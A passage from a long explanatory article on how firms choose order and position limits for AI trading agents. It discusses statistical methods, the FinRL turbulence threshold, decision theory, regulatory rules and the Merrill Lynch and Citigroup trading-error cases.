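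Extreme value theory fills this gap by fitting a curve to the largest observations alone. The analyst picks a high level *u* and measures by how much each observation beyond it exceeds *u*. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale β and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means that extreme values thin out more slowly. The move that a fraction *q* of days exceed is then

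$$x_q = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{Nq}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

where *N* is the number of days and *N*<sub>u</sub> the number beyond *u*.

Suppose the stock fell by more than 4% on 50 of the 2,500 days, and the fitted values are β = 1.5% and ξ = 0.3. The estimated one-in-10,000-day fall is then 23.5%, and the loss budget gives a position limit of about 21,300 shares. But with only 50 observations, the standard error of ξ is about 0.18, so 0.2 and 0.4 are both well within one standard error of the estimate. If β stays the same, a ξ of 0.2 gives a fall of 18.1% and a limit of 27,600 shares, and a ξ of 0.4 gives a fall of 31.5% and a limit of 15,900 shares.

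The analyst also has to choose *u* and *q*. A low *u* includes ordinary days that the theory doesn't cover, while a high one leaves too few observations. Large falls tend to cluster, so 50 bad days may come from only three or four separate crises. The method can show that a 20% stress is not absurdly severe, but it can't show whether 20% or 25% is the better choice.

### After retraining or a change in the market

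An agent's order history reflects the model that produced it, so a limit calculated from that history may not suit a retrained model. Suppose the old model built a holding of 20,000 shares in forty orders of 500, and the retrained model buys all 20,000 at once. A limit calculated from the old orders might be 2,000 shares, which would block every purchase. A limit that is too high is more dangerous. If the old model traded in thousands of shares and the new one trades in lots of 100, a limit of 24,000 lets through an order 240 times the normal size. A firm can run the new model for several weeks without sending its orders and calculate a limit from the orders it proposes, but this data covers only the market conditions of those weeks.

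The history also reflects earlier limits. If a wrapper clips orders at 24,000 shares and more than one proposal in 1,000 reaches that size, the 99.9th percentile of the orders sent becomes 24,000. Setting the limit at twice that percentile raises it to 48,000, and the next recalculation may double it again. Using the proposed orders before clipping avoids this, provided someone first removes the mistaken ones. Position histories have a similar problem because an agent trained under a cap may hold the maximum most of the time, as Chaouki and colleagues showed in a simplified market.

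A market change as simple as a stock split can tighten a limit. If the $50 stock splits two for one, an order of the same value has twice as many shares, so the old share limit allows only half as much value. Changes in volatility are harder to correct for. Hanetho (2023), in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets*, tested agents on natural gas futures from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the energy crisis of 2021. If the stressed move in a loss budget had come from gas prices before the crisis, the budget would probably have allowed positions that were too large. Rescaling the limit with volatility is one response, but it has its own risks.

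### The turbulence threshold in FinRL

Several published agents share a guardrail from FinRL, an open-source library for training trading agents by reinforcement learning. It uses a turbulence index, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, define as

$$\text{turbulence}_t = (y_t-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y_t-\mu)'$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the list of today's returns, μ the average past returns and Σ their covariance matrix, which measures how much each stock varies and how the stocks move together. With a single stock, the index is the square of today's move measured in standard deviations, so a 6% fall in the invented stock gives an index of 9. With 30 stocks, the index averages about 30 over the period used to calculate μ and Σ. It rises when moves are unusually large, or when stocks that normally move together stop doing so.

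When the index exceeds the threshold, Yang and colleagues' agent sells everything and doesn't buy again until the index falls back. They don't publish the threshold, but note that a more cautious investor can lower it.

Other work has reused the rule with various thresholds. FinRL's own tutorial, *Multiple Stock Trading*, calculates the threshold from past data, as do Zou, Lou and colleagues (2022) in *A Novel Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated Stock Trading System*. Yerra and Allam (2026) use a fixed value as a simple filter for market conditions in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which infers investors' preferences from their trades, treats the threshold as one of those preferences and draws it at random.

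| Work | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| FinRL tutorial | 99th percentile of 2009–2018; default of 140 | Sells everything and stops buying |
| Zou and colleagues | 90th percentile of all past values | Stops trading |
| Yerra and Allam | 380 | Stops buying |
| *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 30 to 60 in training | Penalizes purchases |

If the future resembles the past, a threshold at the 99th percentile stops an agent on two or three days a year, and one at the 90th stops it on about 25. Under the tutorial's rule, each interruption means selling the portfolio and buying it back, at a fee of 0.1% each way. Twenty-five separate interruptions would cost about 5% of the account a year, but turbulent days are often consecutive, which would mean fewer interruptions and lower fees.

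A percentile also depends on the data behind it. The FinRL tutorial presents the index as protection against a crisis like that of 2007–2008, but its data begin in January 2009. The code needs a year of history to compute the index, so it sets the first 252 trading days to zero, and all of 2009 enters the calculation as perfectly calm.

A comment in the same code gives 90 to 150 as a reasonable range. These values may not transfer to other systems, because the tutorial applies the formula to price levels, while Yang and colleagues apply it to returns. A stock that climbs steadily for years can end up far above its average price without any large daily moves, so the tutorial's index partly measures how far prices have drifted.

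The response to a breach varies as well. In *FinRL* (2020), which introduced the library, the agent stops buying and sells its shares gradually. In *FinRL* (2021), a later paper on the same library, the agent halts. *StockTradingEnv_FinRLMeta*, the environment for the FinRL Contest trading competition, is meant to force full liquidation, but it replaces every action with a sale of the maximum order size. If that maximum is 100 shares and the agent holds 500, the sale takes five days.

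It's hard to tell from the published results whether any of these thresholds is a good one. Yang and colleagues report a worst drawdown of 9.7% for their combined strategy between 2016 and May 2020, compared with 37.1% for the Dow Jones index, but they don't report a run without the turbulence rule for comparison. One of the three agents in the combination, presumably under the same rule, had a drawdown of 23.7% on its own. Yerra and Allam's main agent, which could keep its existing shares when the threshold was exceeded, had a drawdown of 42.5% in 2019–2023, worse than the 36.7% from holding an equal split of the same stocks.

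The index also has a flaw that no choice of threshold can fix. It squares each move, so a sharp rally raises it as much as an equally sharp crash. Yang and colleagues justify selling everything by assuming that all prices will fall, but the index doesn't measure direction.

These numbers come from research software, so they are weak evidence of what trading desks do. The AI4Finance Foundation, which maintains FinRL, says the library is meant for researchers and students and manages risk only through constraints in the training environment. The foundation advertises separate controls on orders, portfolios and strategies for FinRL's successor.

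### Limits in hedging and short selling

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Gamma and Vega Hedging Using Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to hedge the gamma of options that a dealer trades with clients. Gamma measures exposure to large moves in the underlying asset. In one experiment, the agent reduced gamma only when it exceeded a limit, which the researchers set at 10% of the highest exposure that the unhedged portfolio reached in their simulation. They justified this limit by saying that it "could be an appropriate choice for a trading desk".

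They tested only this value, but found that its effect depended on trading costs. With costs at 0.5% of the option price, waiting for the limit raised the agent's 95th-percentile loss over 30 days from $5.47 to $6.43. With costs at 2%, the loss barely changed, from $13.05 to $13.29. For a simple strategy that removes all the gamma whenever it trades, the limit raised the loss from $5.78 to $7.40 at the lower cost but reduced it from $19.11 to $15.17 at the higher cost. The limit kept that strategy from making expensive small trades, while the agent had already learned to trade less when costs were high. So a limit that suits one strategy may be wrong for another that trades the same instruments.

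A limit based on the largest simulated exposure also tends to rise as the researchers run more simulations, even though the risk is the same. The largest exposure in 50,000 simulated months will usually be higher than the largest in 5,000. A limit based on a percentile would be more stable.

Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, derived a position limit from an assumed largest daily price move, ε. Their agent may sell shares short, but it must always keep enough cash to buy them back after a rise of ε. If the agent starts with cash *v* and no shares, and trading costs a fraction *C* of each order, their constraint works out as

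$$\text{short position} \le \frac{v}{p\,[\,2C+\varepsilon(1+C)\,]}$$

where *p* is the price. This is a loss budget with the whole account as the tolerated loss. For an account of $250,000, the $50 stock, costs of 0.1% and an ε of 20%, it allows a short position of 24,728 shares, slightly below the 25,000 calculated earlier because of the trading costs. If ε is 10%, it allows 48,972.

Their agent doesn't use all of this room. It normally sells short about as many shares as its cash could buy, which is 5,000 here. At an ε of 20%, the price would have to rise by about two thirds before the constraint forced the agent to buy some shares back. The formula is exact, but its guarantee holds only if no daily move exceeds ε. That value is a guess, and a takeover bid can lift a share price by far more than 20% overnight.

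### Testing many thresholds and keeping the best

Instead of using a formula, a firm could run the agent on past data under hundreds of thresholds and keep the most profitable one. Serious losses are rare, so the result may depend on one or two events. Suppose an account had three drawdowns in ten years. It recovered from falls of 5.1% and 6.8%, but the third fall reached 30%. If the firm tests drawdown stops in steps of 0.1%, the best is likely to be 6.9%, because it is the lowest that limits the large loss without selling during either harmless dip. That exact figure depends on the larger harmless dip having ended at 6.8%. If harmless dips all come from the same distribution, there is a one-in-three chance that the next will be larger than both, and the stop will probably then sell just before a recovery.

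Testing more strategies also makes the best result look better than it is. Researchers often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return above the interest rate divided by its volatility. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from four years of data has a standard error of about 0.5. If 100 strategies are worthless and their results are independent, the best will still show a ratio of about 1.25, which looks excellent. Neighboring thresholds give similar results, so a search over one threshold exaggerates performance less than this. A search over five thresholds at once covers many more combinations, so it can exaggerate performance more than a search over one.

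In their first experiments, Théate and Ernst saw that their agent had a strong tendency to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the training data. They also cite a 2014 critique in which Bailey and colleagues accused many finance papers of pseudo-mathematics.

The usual protection is to choose the threshold on one period and test it once on a later one. This works poorly for guardrails that rarely trigger. Yang and colleagues first validated and tuned their agents on three months of data, from October to December 2015, and used the turbulence index at that stage to adjust how cautious the agents were. A threshold at the 99th percentile is exceeded on fewer than one day in an average quarter, so three months of data will usually show no difference between it and a higher threshold.

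A longer history doesn't help if the backtest leaves out the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. Yang et al. and Théate and Ernst both assume that the agent's orders don't move prices. Under that assumption, a search for the most profitable order limit gives no reason to choose 24,000 shares of the invented stock over 1,000,000.

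## How can one value be defended when several would do?

A firm can defend an order limit by comparing the cost of blocking sound orders with the cost of letting harmful ones through. For the $50 stock, the formulas based on past orders, volume and market impact gave limits from 24,000 to 62,500 shares, but none of them included this comparison.

### Where the two costs balance

Suppose raising an order limit by 1,000 shares would let through four more sound orders a year and one more error every ten years. If a false block costs $500 and the error would lose $20,000, the firm would save $2,000 a year on false blocks but lose the same amount, on average, to errors, so it would gain nothing by raising the limit.

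To turn this into a formula, let π be the probability that an order is an error, ℓ(*x*) the loss from an erroneous order for *x* shares, and *c* the cost of a false block. The densities *f*<sub>e</sub>(*x*) and *f*<sub>s</sub>(*x*) measure how common the size *x* is among erroneous orders and among sound ones. With a limit of *T* shares, the expected cost per order is

$$C(T)=\pi\int_0^T \ell(x)\,f_e(x)\,dx+(1-\pi)\,c\int_T^\infty f_s(x)\,dx$$

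The first integral covers the errors small enough to pass, and the second covers the sound orders large enough to hit the limit. At the cheapest limit a small change in *T* makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

$$\pi\,\ell(T)\,f_e(T)=(1-\pi)\,c\,f_s(T)$$

The firm should start blocking orders at the size where the expected loss from letting erroneous orders through equals the expected cost of blocking sound ones. The expected loss is the probability of an error, times the density of erroneous orders at that size, times the loss from such an order. The expected cost is the probability that an order is sound, times the density of sound orders at that size, times the cost of a false block.

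Dividing one side by the other shows that, at the limit, the odds that an order is an error equal *c*/ℓ(*T*). With a cost of $500 and a loss of $20,000, those odds are 1 to 40, so the firm should start blocking at a size where 40 out of every 41 orders are sound. The limit may therefore be set correctly even if a trader rightly complains that it mostly stops good orders.

The equation can also hold at a peak of the cost curve. The solution is a minimum if errors become more costly, relative to sound orders, as order size increases. If a few clients regularly send very large sound orders, the curve may have several low points, and the firm is probably better off giving those clients a separate limit.

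### A worked example with invented numbers

Few firms know these densities, but a firm can estimate the totals for several candidate limits. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Order limit (shares) | False blocks a year | Their cost at $500 each | Yearly losses from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 25,000 | 30 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
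| 50,000 | 5 | $2,500 | $150,000 | $152,500 |
| 100,000 | 1 | $500 | $400,000 | $400,500 |

The limit of 25,000 is the cheapest. The $500 is the number that people are most likely to dispute, so it is worth finding out how wrong it would have to be to change the answer. The limits of 10,000 and 25,000 cost the same when

$$200c+20{,}000=30c+60{,}000$$

which gives a *c* of about $235. The limits of 25,000 and 50,000 cost the same when

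$$30c+60{,}000=5c+150{,}000$$

which gives $3,600. So 25,000 is the best of the four for any cost between about $235 and $3,600. Someone who thinks a false block costs $300 and someone who thinks it costs $3,000 disagree by a factor of ten, but they should choose the same limit.

The loss estimates can be wrong too. If a false block does cost $500, 25,000 remains the cheapest threshold even if the firm has overestimated every loss in the table sevenfold. But if the true losses are more than 2.1 times the estimates, 10,000 becomes the cheapest. The firm should therefore worry more about underestimating the losses than overestimating them.

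The table compares only four limits, so the best limit may not be among them. A smooth curve through the same numbers has its lowest point near 19,500 shares, at about $69,600 a year. The curve is quite flat there. A limit of 15,000 costs about $75,700 and one of 25,000 costs $75,000, so any limit between them costs at most about $6,000 a year more than the minimum. That difference is surely smaller than the error in the estimates. The calculation gives good reasons to reject 50,000 but hardly any reason to prefer 19,000 to 21,000.

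### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis finds the value at which a decision would change. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it to regulators who can't put a number on the benefits of a rule. The regulator asks how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs.

In one of his examples, a company is thinking of investing in apartments without knowing what rent they will bring. The investment pays if the rent is above $800 a month, and worse apartments nearby rent for $900. The company can go ahead without a forecast because $900 is a lower bound on the rent and is already above $800.

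The same approach works for the cost of a false block. An order for 25,000 to 50,000 shares of the $50 stock is worth $1.25 million to $2.5 million. If the agent typically earns 0.05% of the value it trades, losing such an order altogether costs $625 to $1,250. This estimate is crude, but it lies well inside the range from $235 to $3,600.

Where no such bounds exist, Sunstein suggests a comparison with something that already has a price. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although on most reasonable assumptions the measured benefits fell at least $200 million short of the costs. The department appealed to unmeasured benefits, such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of having killed their own child. US agencies valued a statistical life at about $9 million, so to close the gap those benefits had to be worth as much as preventing about 22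 deaths. The department never did a formal break-even analysis, and Sunstein finds it unclear what one would have looked like.

If comparisons fail as well, he wants the regulator to state what it doesn't know and the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile. The trading firm would write that 25,000 is the best of the four limits if a false block costs between $235 and $3,600, so that a critic knows to examine the cost of a false block.

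### Objections to break-even analysis

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that people who can't estimate a quantity can be trusted to put bounds on it. Groups tend to converge on one view and overlook evidence against it. Years without a disaster also make a risk look negligible. The people responsible took such risks too lightly before the blowout of a deep-water oil rig and before the tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns.

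He also points out that a harm can be well below the break-even value in most cases and far above it in a few. Most false blocks, for example, cost a few hundred dollars, but the one at the Citigroup subsidiary in 2018 ended in a loss of $2.7 million. If one false block in 500 went that badly, the average cost would rise by $5,400, and 50,000 would become the cheapest limit in the table. At 30 false blocks a year, this would happen about once in 17 years, so the firm's records could easily contain no example. The firm can take reassurance from the range of $235 to $3,600 only if it has considered these rare cases.

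Farber also objects that break-even analysis encourages a yes-or-no decision. When the US Department of Justice proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons, the standards passed the break-even test so easily that commentators asked for stricter ones. The department refused, on grounds that Farber calls dubious. A trading firm makes the same mistake if it only shows that a limit of 50,000 is better than no limit. It can avoid this by comparing each limit with the ones just above and below it, as the table does.

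Figures borrowed from another setting can also mislead. Farber objects to using the value of a statistical life to judge the worth of sea otters or wheelchair access because the figures measure different things. A firm makes the same mistake if it estimates the cost of a false block for an agent that trades for profit and applies that estimate to an agent that hedges. A false block loses the firm a small expected gain in the first case but leaves it exposed to a risk it meant to remove in the second.

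Scholars disagree about whether such calculations belong in finance at all. Coates, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, examined six rules, including the Basel III capital requirements for banks, and concluded that their costs and benefits can only be "guesstimated". *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* replies that regulators can use break-even analysis in this situation, though it falls short of a full analysis. A trading firm can estimate the cost of false blocks better than either side assumes a regulator could, because it can count them and check what happened to each order. Its estimates of the cost of missed errors are much weaker. An average loss of $400,000 a year may represent a single loss of $4 million every ten years, and a firm that has never had such a loss is guessing at the average.

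### When the error rate is unknown and the loss could be ruinous

A new agent has no error rate to put into the formula. If it has sent 10,000 orders without an error, a standard statistical bound puts its error rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. An agent that sends 500 orders a day, or 125,000 a year, could still make about 37 errors a year. The bound holds only if the agent and the market stay the same.

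Averages are also a poor guide when one loss can end the business. For example, a hypothetical firm has $2 million of capital. A fault makes its agent send maximum-size buy orders, the position limit fails, and ten orders fill before anyone stops it. If the firm loses 10% of the orders' value, it loses $500,000 with an order limit of 10,000 shares, $1.25 million with 25,000, $2.5 million with 50,000 and $5 million with 100,000. The two highest limits would bankrupt the firm, so it could not make the money back in later years.

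One response is to use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is 10,000. But if a limit of 1,000 were added to the list, it would rank higher, and a limit of zero, which stops the agent from trading, would rank highest of all. The rule therefore gives no reason to stop tightening the limit before it reaches zero.

Sunstein seems to have become less favorable to maximin. His book *Laws of Fear* calls it appealing whenever probabilities are unknown, particularly if the outcomes are extremely bad. His article *Maximin* concludes that it is generally a bad idea for regulation, though attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are both very bad and not improbable. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he warns that removing the worst case can impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits and create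 new risks of unknown size. For example, setting a hedging agent's order limit to zero prevents erroneous trades but creates a new risk, because the firm's options are left unhedged and a market crash could still ruin it.

Worst cases are better used narrowly. Farber describes safe minimum standards, which discard options known to be dangerous, and reliability constraints, which keep the odds of a specified disaster below a set level. The invented firm would discard the limits of 50,000 and 100,000 because a plausible fault would bankrupt it, then choose the remaining limit with the lowest cost, which is again 25,000. But that choice depends on the fault, because if 16 orders filled instead of ten, a limit of 25,000 would also use up the whole $2 million.

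Another method takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. Say the agent earns $400,000 in a good year with a limit of 25,000 and $250,000 with a limit of 10,000, while the bad outcomes are the losses of $1.25 million and $500,000 above. With a weight of *w* on the bad outcome, the higher limit is better if

$$400{,}000(1-w)-1{,}250{,}000\,w>250{,}000(1-w)-500{,}000\,w$$

This holds only when *w* is below one sixth. The firm has replaced a question about shares with one about its own pessimism, which may be easier to discuss but also has no correct answer. Gersen and Vermeule argue similarly in *Thin Rationality Review* that when the facts don't settle a government agency's choice, rational choice theory leaves the agency free to decide how pessimistic to be.

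### Starting low and loosening later

A firm that doesn't know the error rate can start with a limit it expects to be too tight and raise it as evidence comes in. The best argument for starting low is that someone can review a blocked order and decide whether it was sound, usually for a few hundred dollars, whereas the firm finds out that a limit is too loose mainly by losing money.

This caution leads to more false blocks. At $500 each, they cost the firm $85,000 a year more under a limit of 10,000 shares than under one of 25,000. The firm also gets evidence only about orders the agent was allowed to place, so a year of clean trading in orders below 10,000 shares shows little about how the market would react to an order of 25,000.

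Some risks are too rare for this method. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 orders without an error, which takes 60 trading days at 500 orders a day. If an error would be ruinous and the firm can accept a rate of only one in a million, it needs 3 million clean orders, which takes 24 years. A clean record can therefore justify loosening a limit that guards against ordinary errors, but the firm must base a limit that protects its survival on its capital and the worst fault it can imagine.

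Quiet periods also encourage people to loosen limits too much, for the reason Farber gives about disasters that haven't happened yet. It helps to write down the conditions for each increase in advance, including the number of orders reviewed and the highest limit the firm's capital allows. Otherwise, people may raise the temporary limit whenever it is inconvenient.

### What a fixed line is good for

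A fixed limit has practical benefits that don't depend on its exact value. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is settled before people act, from standards, whose content is settled afterwards. "No order above 20,000 shares" is a rule, while "no unreasonably large order" is a standard because someone has to decide later what was unreasonable.

Rules generally take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules have the advantage when the same decision comes up often. A person who spent one minute judging each of the agent's 125,000 orders a year would need about 2,080 hours, which is a full-time job. A computer can compare each order with a threshold of 20,000 in a tiny fraction of a second. The firm could use a second model to judge which orders are reasonable, but the guardrail would then be another learned system whose mistakes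 are hard to predict.

A rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover, which are the false blocks and missed errors in the formula. More detail can reduce them, and Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from whether the content is settled in advance. A limit that depends on volume and the time of day is still a rule if the firm decides beforehand how to calculate it.

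A fixed limit also guards against a series of small increases. A trader might ask for a limit of 26,000 instead of 25,000 because of one promising order. The extra risk is tiny, so refusing looks pedantic, but the same argument works again at 26,000. A firm that judges each increase separately may never find one worth refusing, and 18 increases of 4% double the limit.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains why some stopping places are easier to defend than others. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and stay there, whereas if he retreats to 49%, the other side expects him to keep retreating. The difference in money is small, but he can answer the question "If not here, where?" only at 50%. Schelling calls such a place a focal point, one that people expect each other to expect.

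Schelling tested the idea with informal questionnaires. When pairs of people had to divide $100 without communicating, and got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100, 36 of 40 claimed $50. In another test, people played two commanders who had to choose the same boundary on a map to avoid a battle. Most chose the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

Unlike these people, traders and risk managers can talk to each other, but Schelling argues that focal points influence open negotiations too. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* discusses one reason, which applies when there is a fixed deadline: at the last moment nobody has time to reply, so the parties must choose as if they couldn't talk.

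A round limit is easy to remember for the engineers who write the wrapper, the risk managers who run the gateway and the broker. If they all know that the limit is 20,000 shares, an executed order for 23,000 is enough to show them that a control has failed. A limit of 19,500 would save about $100 a year on the smooth curve, but it is worth giving up that saving for a number that people are less likely to get wrong.

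The most stable limits often mark a difference in kind rather than degree. Schelling notes that "no gas" was a workable limit in the Second World War because "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. "No short selling" and "no options" have the same advantage over a maximum short position. They also rule out more trades, so they are worth considering but not always preferable.

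### When a round number passes for a reason

One objection is that this reasoning makes a bad threshold easy to defend. People are drawn to round numbers and past decisions, whether or not there is a good reason for them. Schelling writes that a car salesman who calculates a lowest price of $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to take off the $7.63. He also describes how governments discussed many formulas for funding UNRRA, an international relief agency, during the Second World War and settled on 1% of national product, the simplest formula and the roundest number. He says precedents have an influence far beyond their logical importance, and admits that the outcomes of his games were rather arbitrary and not especially fair.

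So a focal point can explain why people agree on a number, but it doesn't show that the number is good. In the invented example, 50,000 is as round as 20,000 but costs more than twice as much. A copied limit can be worse, since an order for 25,000 shares is 2.5% of average daily volume in the $50 stock but 50% in a stock that trades an average of 50,000 shares a day.

Inventing a reason for a limit does harm later. Suppose a firm sets a limit of 25,000 because the number is round, but records that it chose 2.5% of average daily volume. When volume doubles, a new risk manager reads the record and raises the limit to 50,000, although the firm's capital and the agent's error rate haven't changed. The pressure to invent reasons is familiar in law. A review on the legal website Jotwell suggests that legal culture encourages "a kind of lying where law and reason run out", and raises the question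 of whether the lies might have benefits. Any benefits are hard to see in a trading firm, because somebody will eventually use the stated reason to change the number.

### A line, a range and a point

The firm can clear up much of the confusion by separating three claims that each need different support: that it needs a threshold, that a certain range of values is justified, and that the chosen value within that range is the right one to use.

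| Claim | What supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs a fixed order limit | The agent can send an order that the firm can't afford, and nobody can judge every order in time | Another control that already prevents the same loss |
| The limit should be between 15,000 and 25,000 shares | Estimates of both kinds of error, and the worst loss the firm can survive | Better estimates that move the range |
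| The limit should be 20,000 | The number is in the range, easy to remember and the same for everyone | A practical reason to use another number in the range |

People arguing about thresholds often use evidence for one claim to defend another. A firm that describes a serious trading accident has shown why it needs a limit, but the accident may support 15,000 and 25,000 equally well. A critic who shows that 21,000 would work as well as 20,000 has not shown that the range of acceptable values is wrong or that the limit should be removed. The range is itself inexact, because its ends depend on how much more than the minimum cost the firm will accept.

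Choosing 20,000 can be sensible even though the error costs don't favor it over other values in the range. Vermeule (2015), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, calls a decision rationally arbitrary if there is no direct reason for the particular choice but there are good reasons to choose something. He thinks even a coin flip can be rational in such cases. For the trading firm, a coin flip has the advantage that lobbying can't influence the result. If a trader whose usual order is 24,000 shares argues for the top of the range, the firm should ask whether the choice is arbitrary for him, since a higher value may suit his orders.

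Sunstein borrows a distinction between choosing, which rests on reasons, and picking, which people do when working out the reasons isn't worth the effort. He warns that a government agency that picks will have to explain itself. The trading firm can explain that it chose the range from 15,000 to 25,000 because every limit in it costs at most about $6,000 a year more than the cheapest limit and leaves the firm solvent after the fault it planned for. It picked 20,000 because that is a round number near the middle.

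## What must a firm show a regulator about the limits it chose?

A firm that picks an order limit of 20,000 shares may have to defend it to a regulator as well as its own traders. US, British and EU rules all require trading limits but let firms choose the numbers. Regulators judge whether those numbers were reasonable, often after an accident.

### Rules that leave out the numbers

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC (2010) adopted for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or a similar venue. It covers the broker's own trades as well as its customers', so a hedge fund's learned agent has to trade within its broker's limits. The rule applies equally to orders from computers and from people.

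The broker must refuse orders that would take a customer past a credit threshold, or the broker's own trading past a capital threshold. It must also refuse orders that look like mistakes because they repeat earlier orders or fall outside "appropriate" limits on price or size. The controls must be "reasonably designed" and run automatically before an order reaches the market. The broker's chief executive must certify them every year.

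Firms need thresholds on total exposure because a faulty algorithm can do damage using only small orders. The SEC gives the example of an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, which almost any order limit would allow, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the orders total $720 million.

The SEC set no threshold values and rejected a "one-size-fits-all" standard because a broker that serves only small investors may need different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. It expects each broker to look into a customer's business, finances and trading patterns, choose a threshold, record the decision and adjust the threshold when circumstances change. The differences among brokers are a good reason not to impose one dollar limit on everyone, but a weaker reason not to impose a formula, such as a maximum share of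 average daily volume, which would at least adjust to each stock.

Some firms that commented on the proposal wanted more guidance. The rule calls for thresholds "more finely-tuned" by sector or security where appropriate. One commenter called this vague and worried that a broker could break the rule by not tuning enough. The SEC kept the wording and said it was meant to give brokers flexibility. In Kaplow's terms, "appropriate" is a standard and the firm's own threshold is a rule, so the firm bears the risk that the regulator will later disagree with its number.

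The SEC allows a broker to divide a customer's credit limit among exchanges, for example by splitting $1 million into $200,000 for each of five, but the broker can't then raise the limit on one exchange because the customer has room left on another. Orders count toward the limit when they enter the market, whether or not they have filled. If a customer's orders rarely fill, the broker may count them at less than their full value, provided it keeps checking the model it uses to set the discount. This discount is risky for a learned agent because a malfunction can change how many of its orders fill.

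The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that choosing a dollar threshold takes "reasonable business judgment". The broker should be prepared to show why it chose the threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the threshold is still suitable. The broker may change a threshold after an order has hit it, if it follows its procedures and records the reasons. These are staff views and don't have the force of rules.

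The EU's counterpart is RTS 6, a technical standard for algorithmic trading. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. RTS 6 lists the types of control a firm needs, including price collars and maximum order sizes, but gives no values. The FCA summarizes the requirement as controls "set at appropriate levels", and firms must assess their own compliance. The PRA's rulebook similarly requires "appropriate trading thresholds and limits".

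### Merrill Lynch's limits of millions of shares

The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. One order could be about 63 times the daily volume. A trader who meant to buy a day's volume and typed an extra zero would still have been far below the limit. Some trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill Lynch cut to 50,000 after the SEC began to investigate.

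Merrill Lynch's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the case, describes some of them. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 Tyco shares to the market all at once instead of spreading it over the day, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%.

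The customer wanted 200,000 Tyco shares, so a limit on the whole order would have had to allow it. A much lower limit on the amount sent to the exchange at one time could have stopped the mistake without blocking the customer's order.

*Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, 2016) describes the worst accident, which involved Anadarko Petroleum. With less than a minute left in the trading day, a trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares, about 12% of average daily volume. Part of the order seemed to be stuck, so the trader entered another for 150,000 shares with an aggressive execution strategy. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

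A limit of 30% of average daily volume would have allowed both orders. A price collar would have been more useful. If Merrill Lynch's software had converted the orders into limit orders 5% below the last price, the selling would have stopped at $85.73. The exchanges found that some of the firm's desks had no control comparing order prices with quoted prices until after the rule's compliance date in July 2011. They also judged the size limits together with the other controls and found them too high for a firm without additional checks.

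Merrill Lynch had plenty of evidence that its limits weren't working. From July 2011 to October 2014, it filed more than 200 requests with the exchanges to treat trades as clearly erroneous. According to SEC Actions, the firm's periodic reviews confirmed that its controls functioned as expected, but the firm didn't consider whether such high thresholds were effective. A limit of 25 million shares would pass that kind of review as long as the software blocked larger orders.

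The firm paid $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for share-index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked close enough to the expected figure.

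A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 of them as hard blocks. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once. The trader then clicked OK on a final confirmation that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
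| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest went to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| That system refused some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm received the others | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further controls suspended most of these during trading | 242 | $163 billion |

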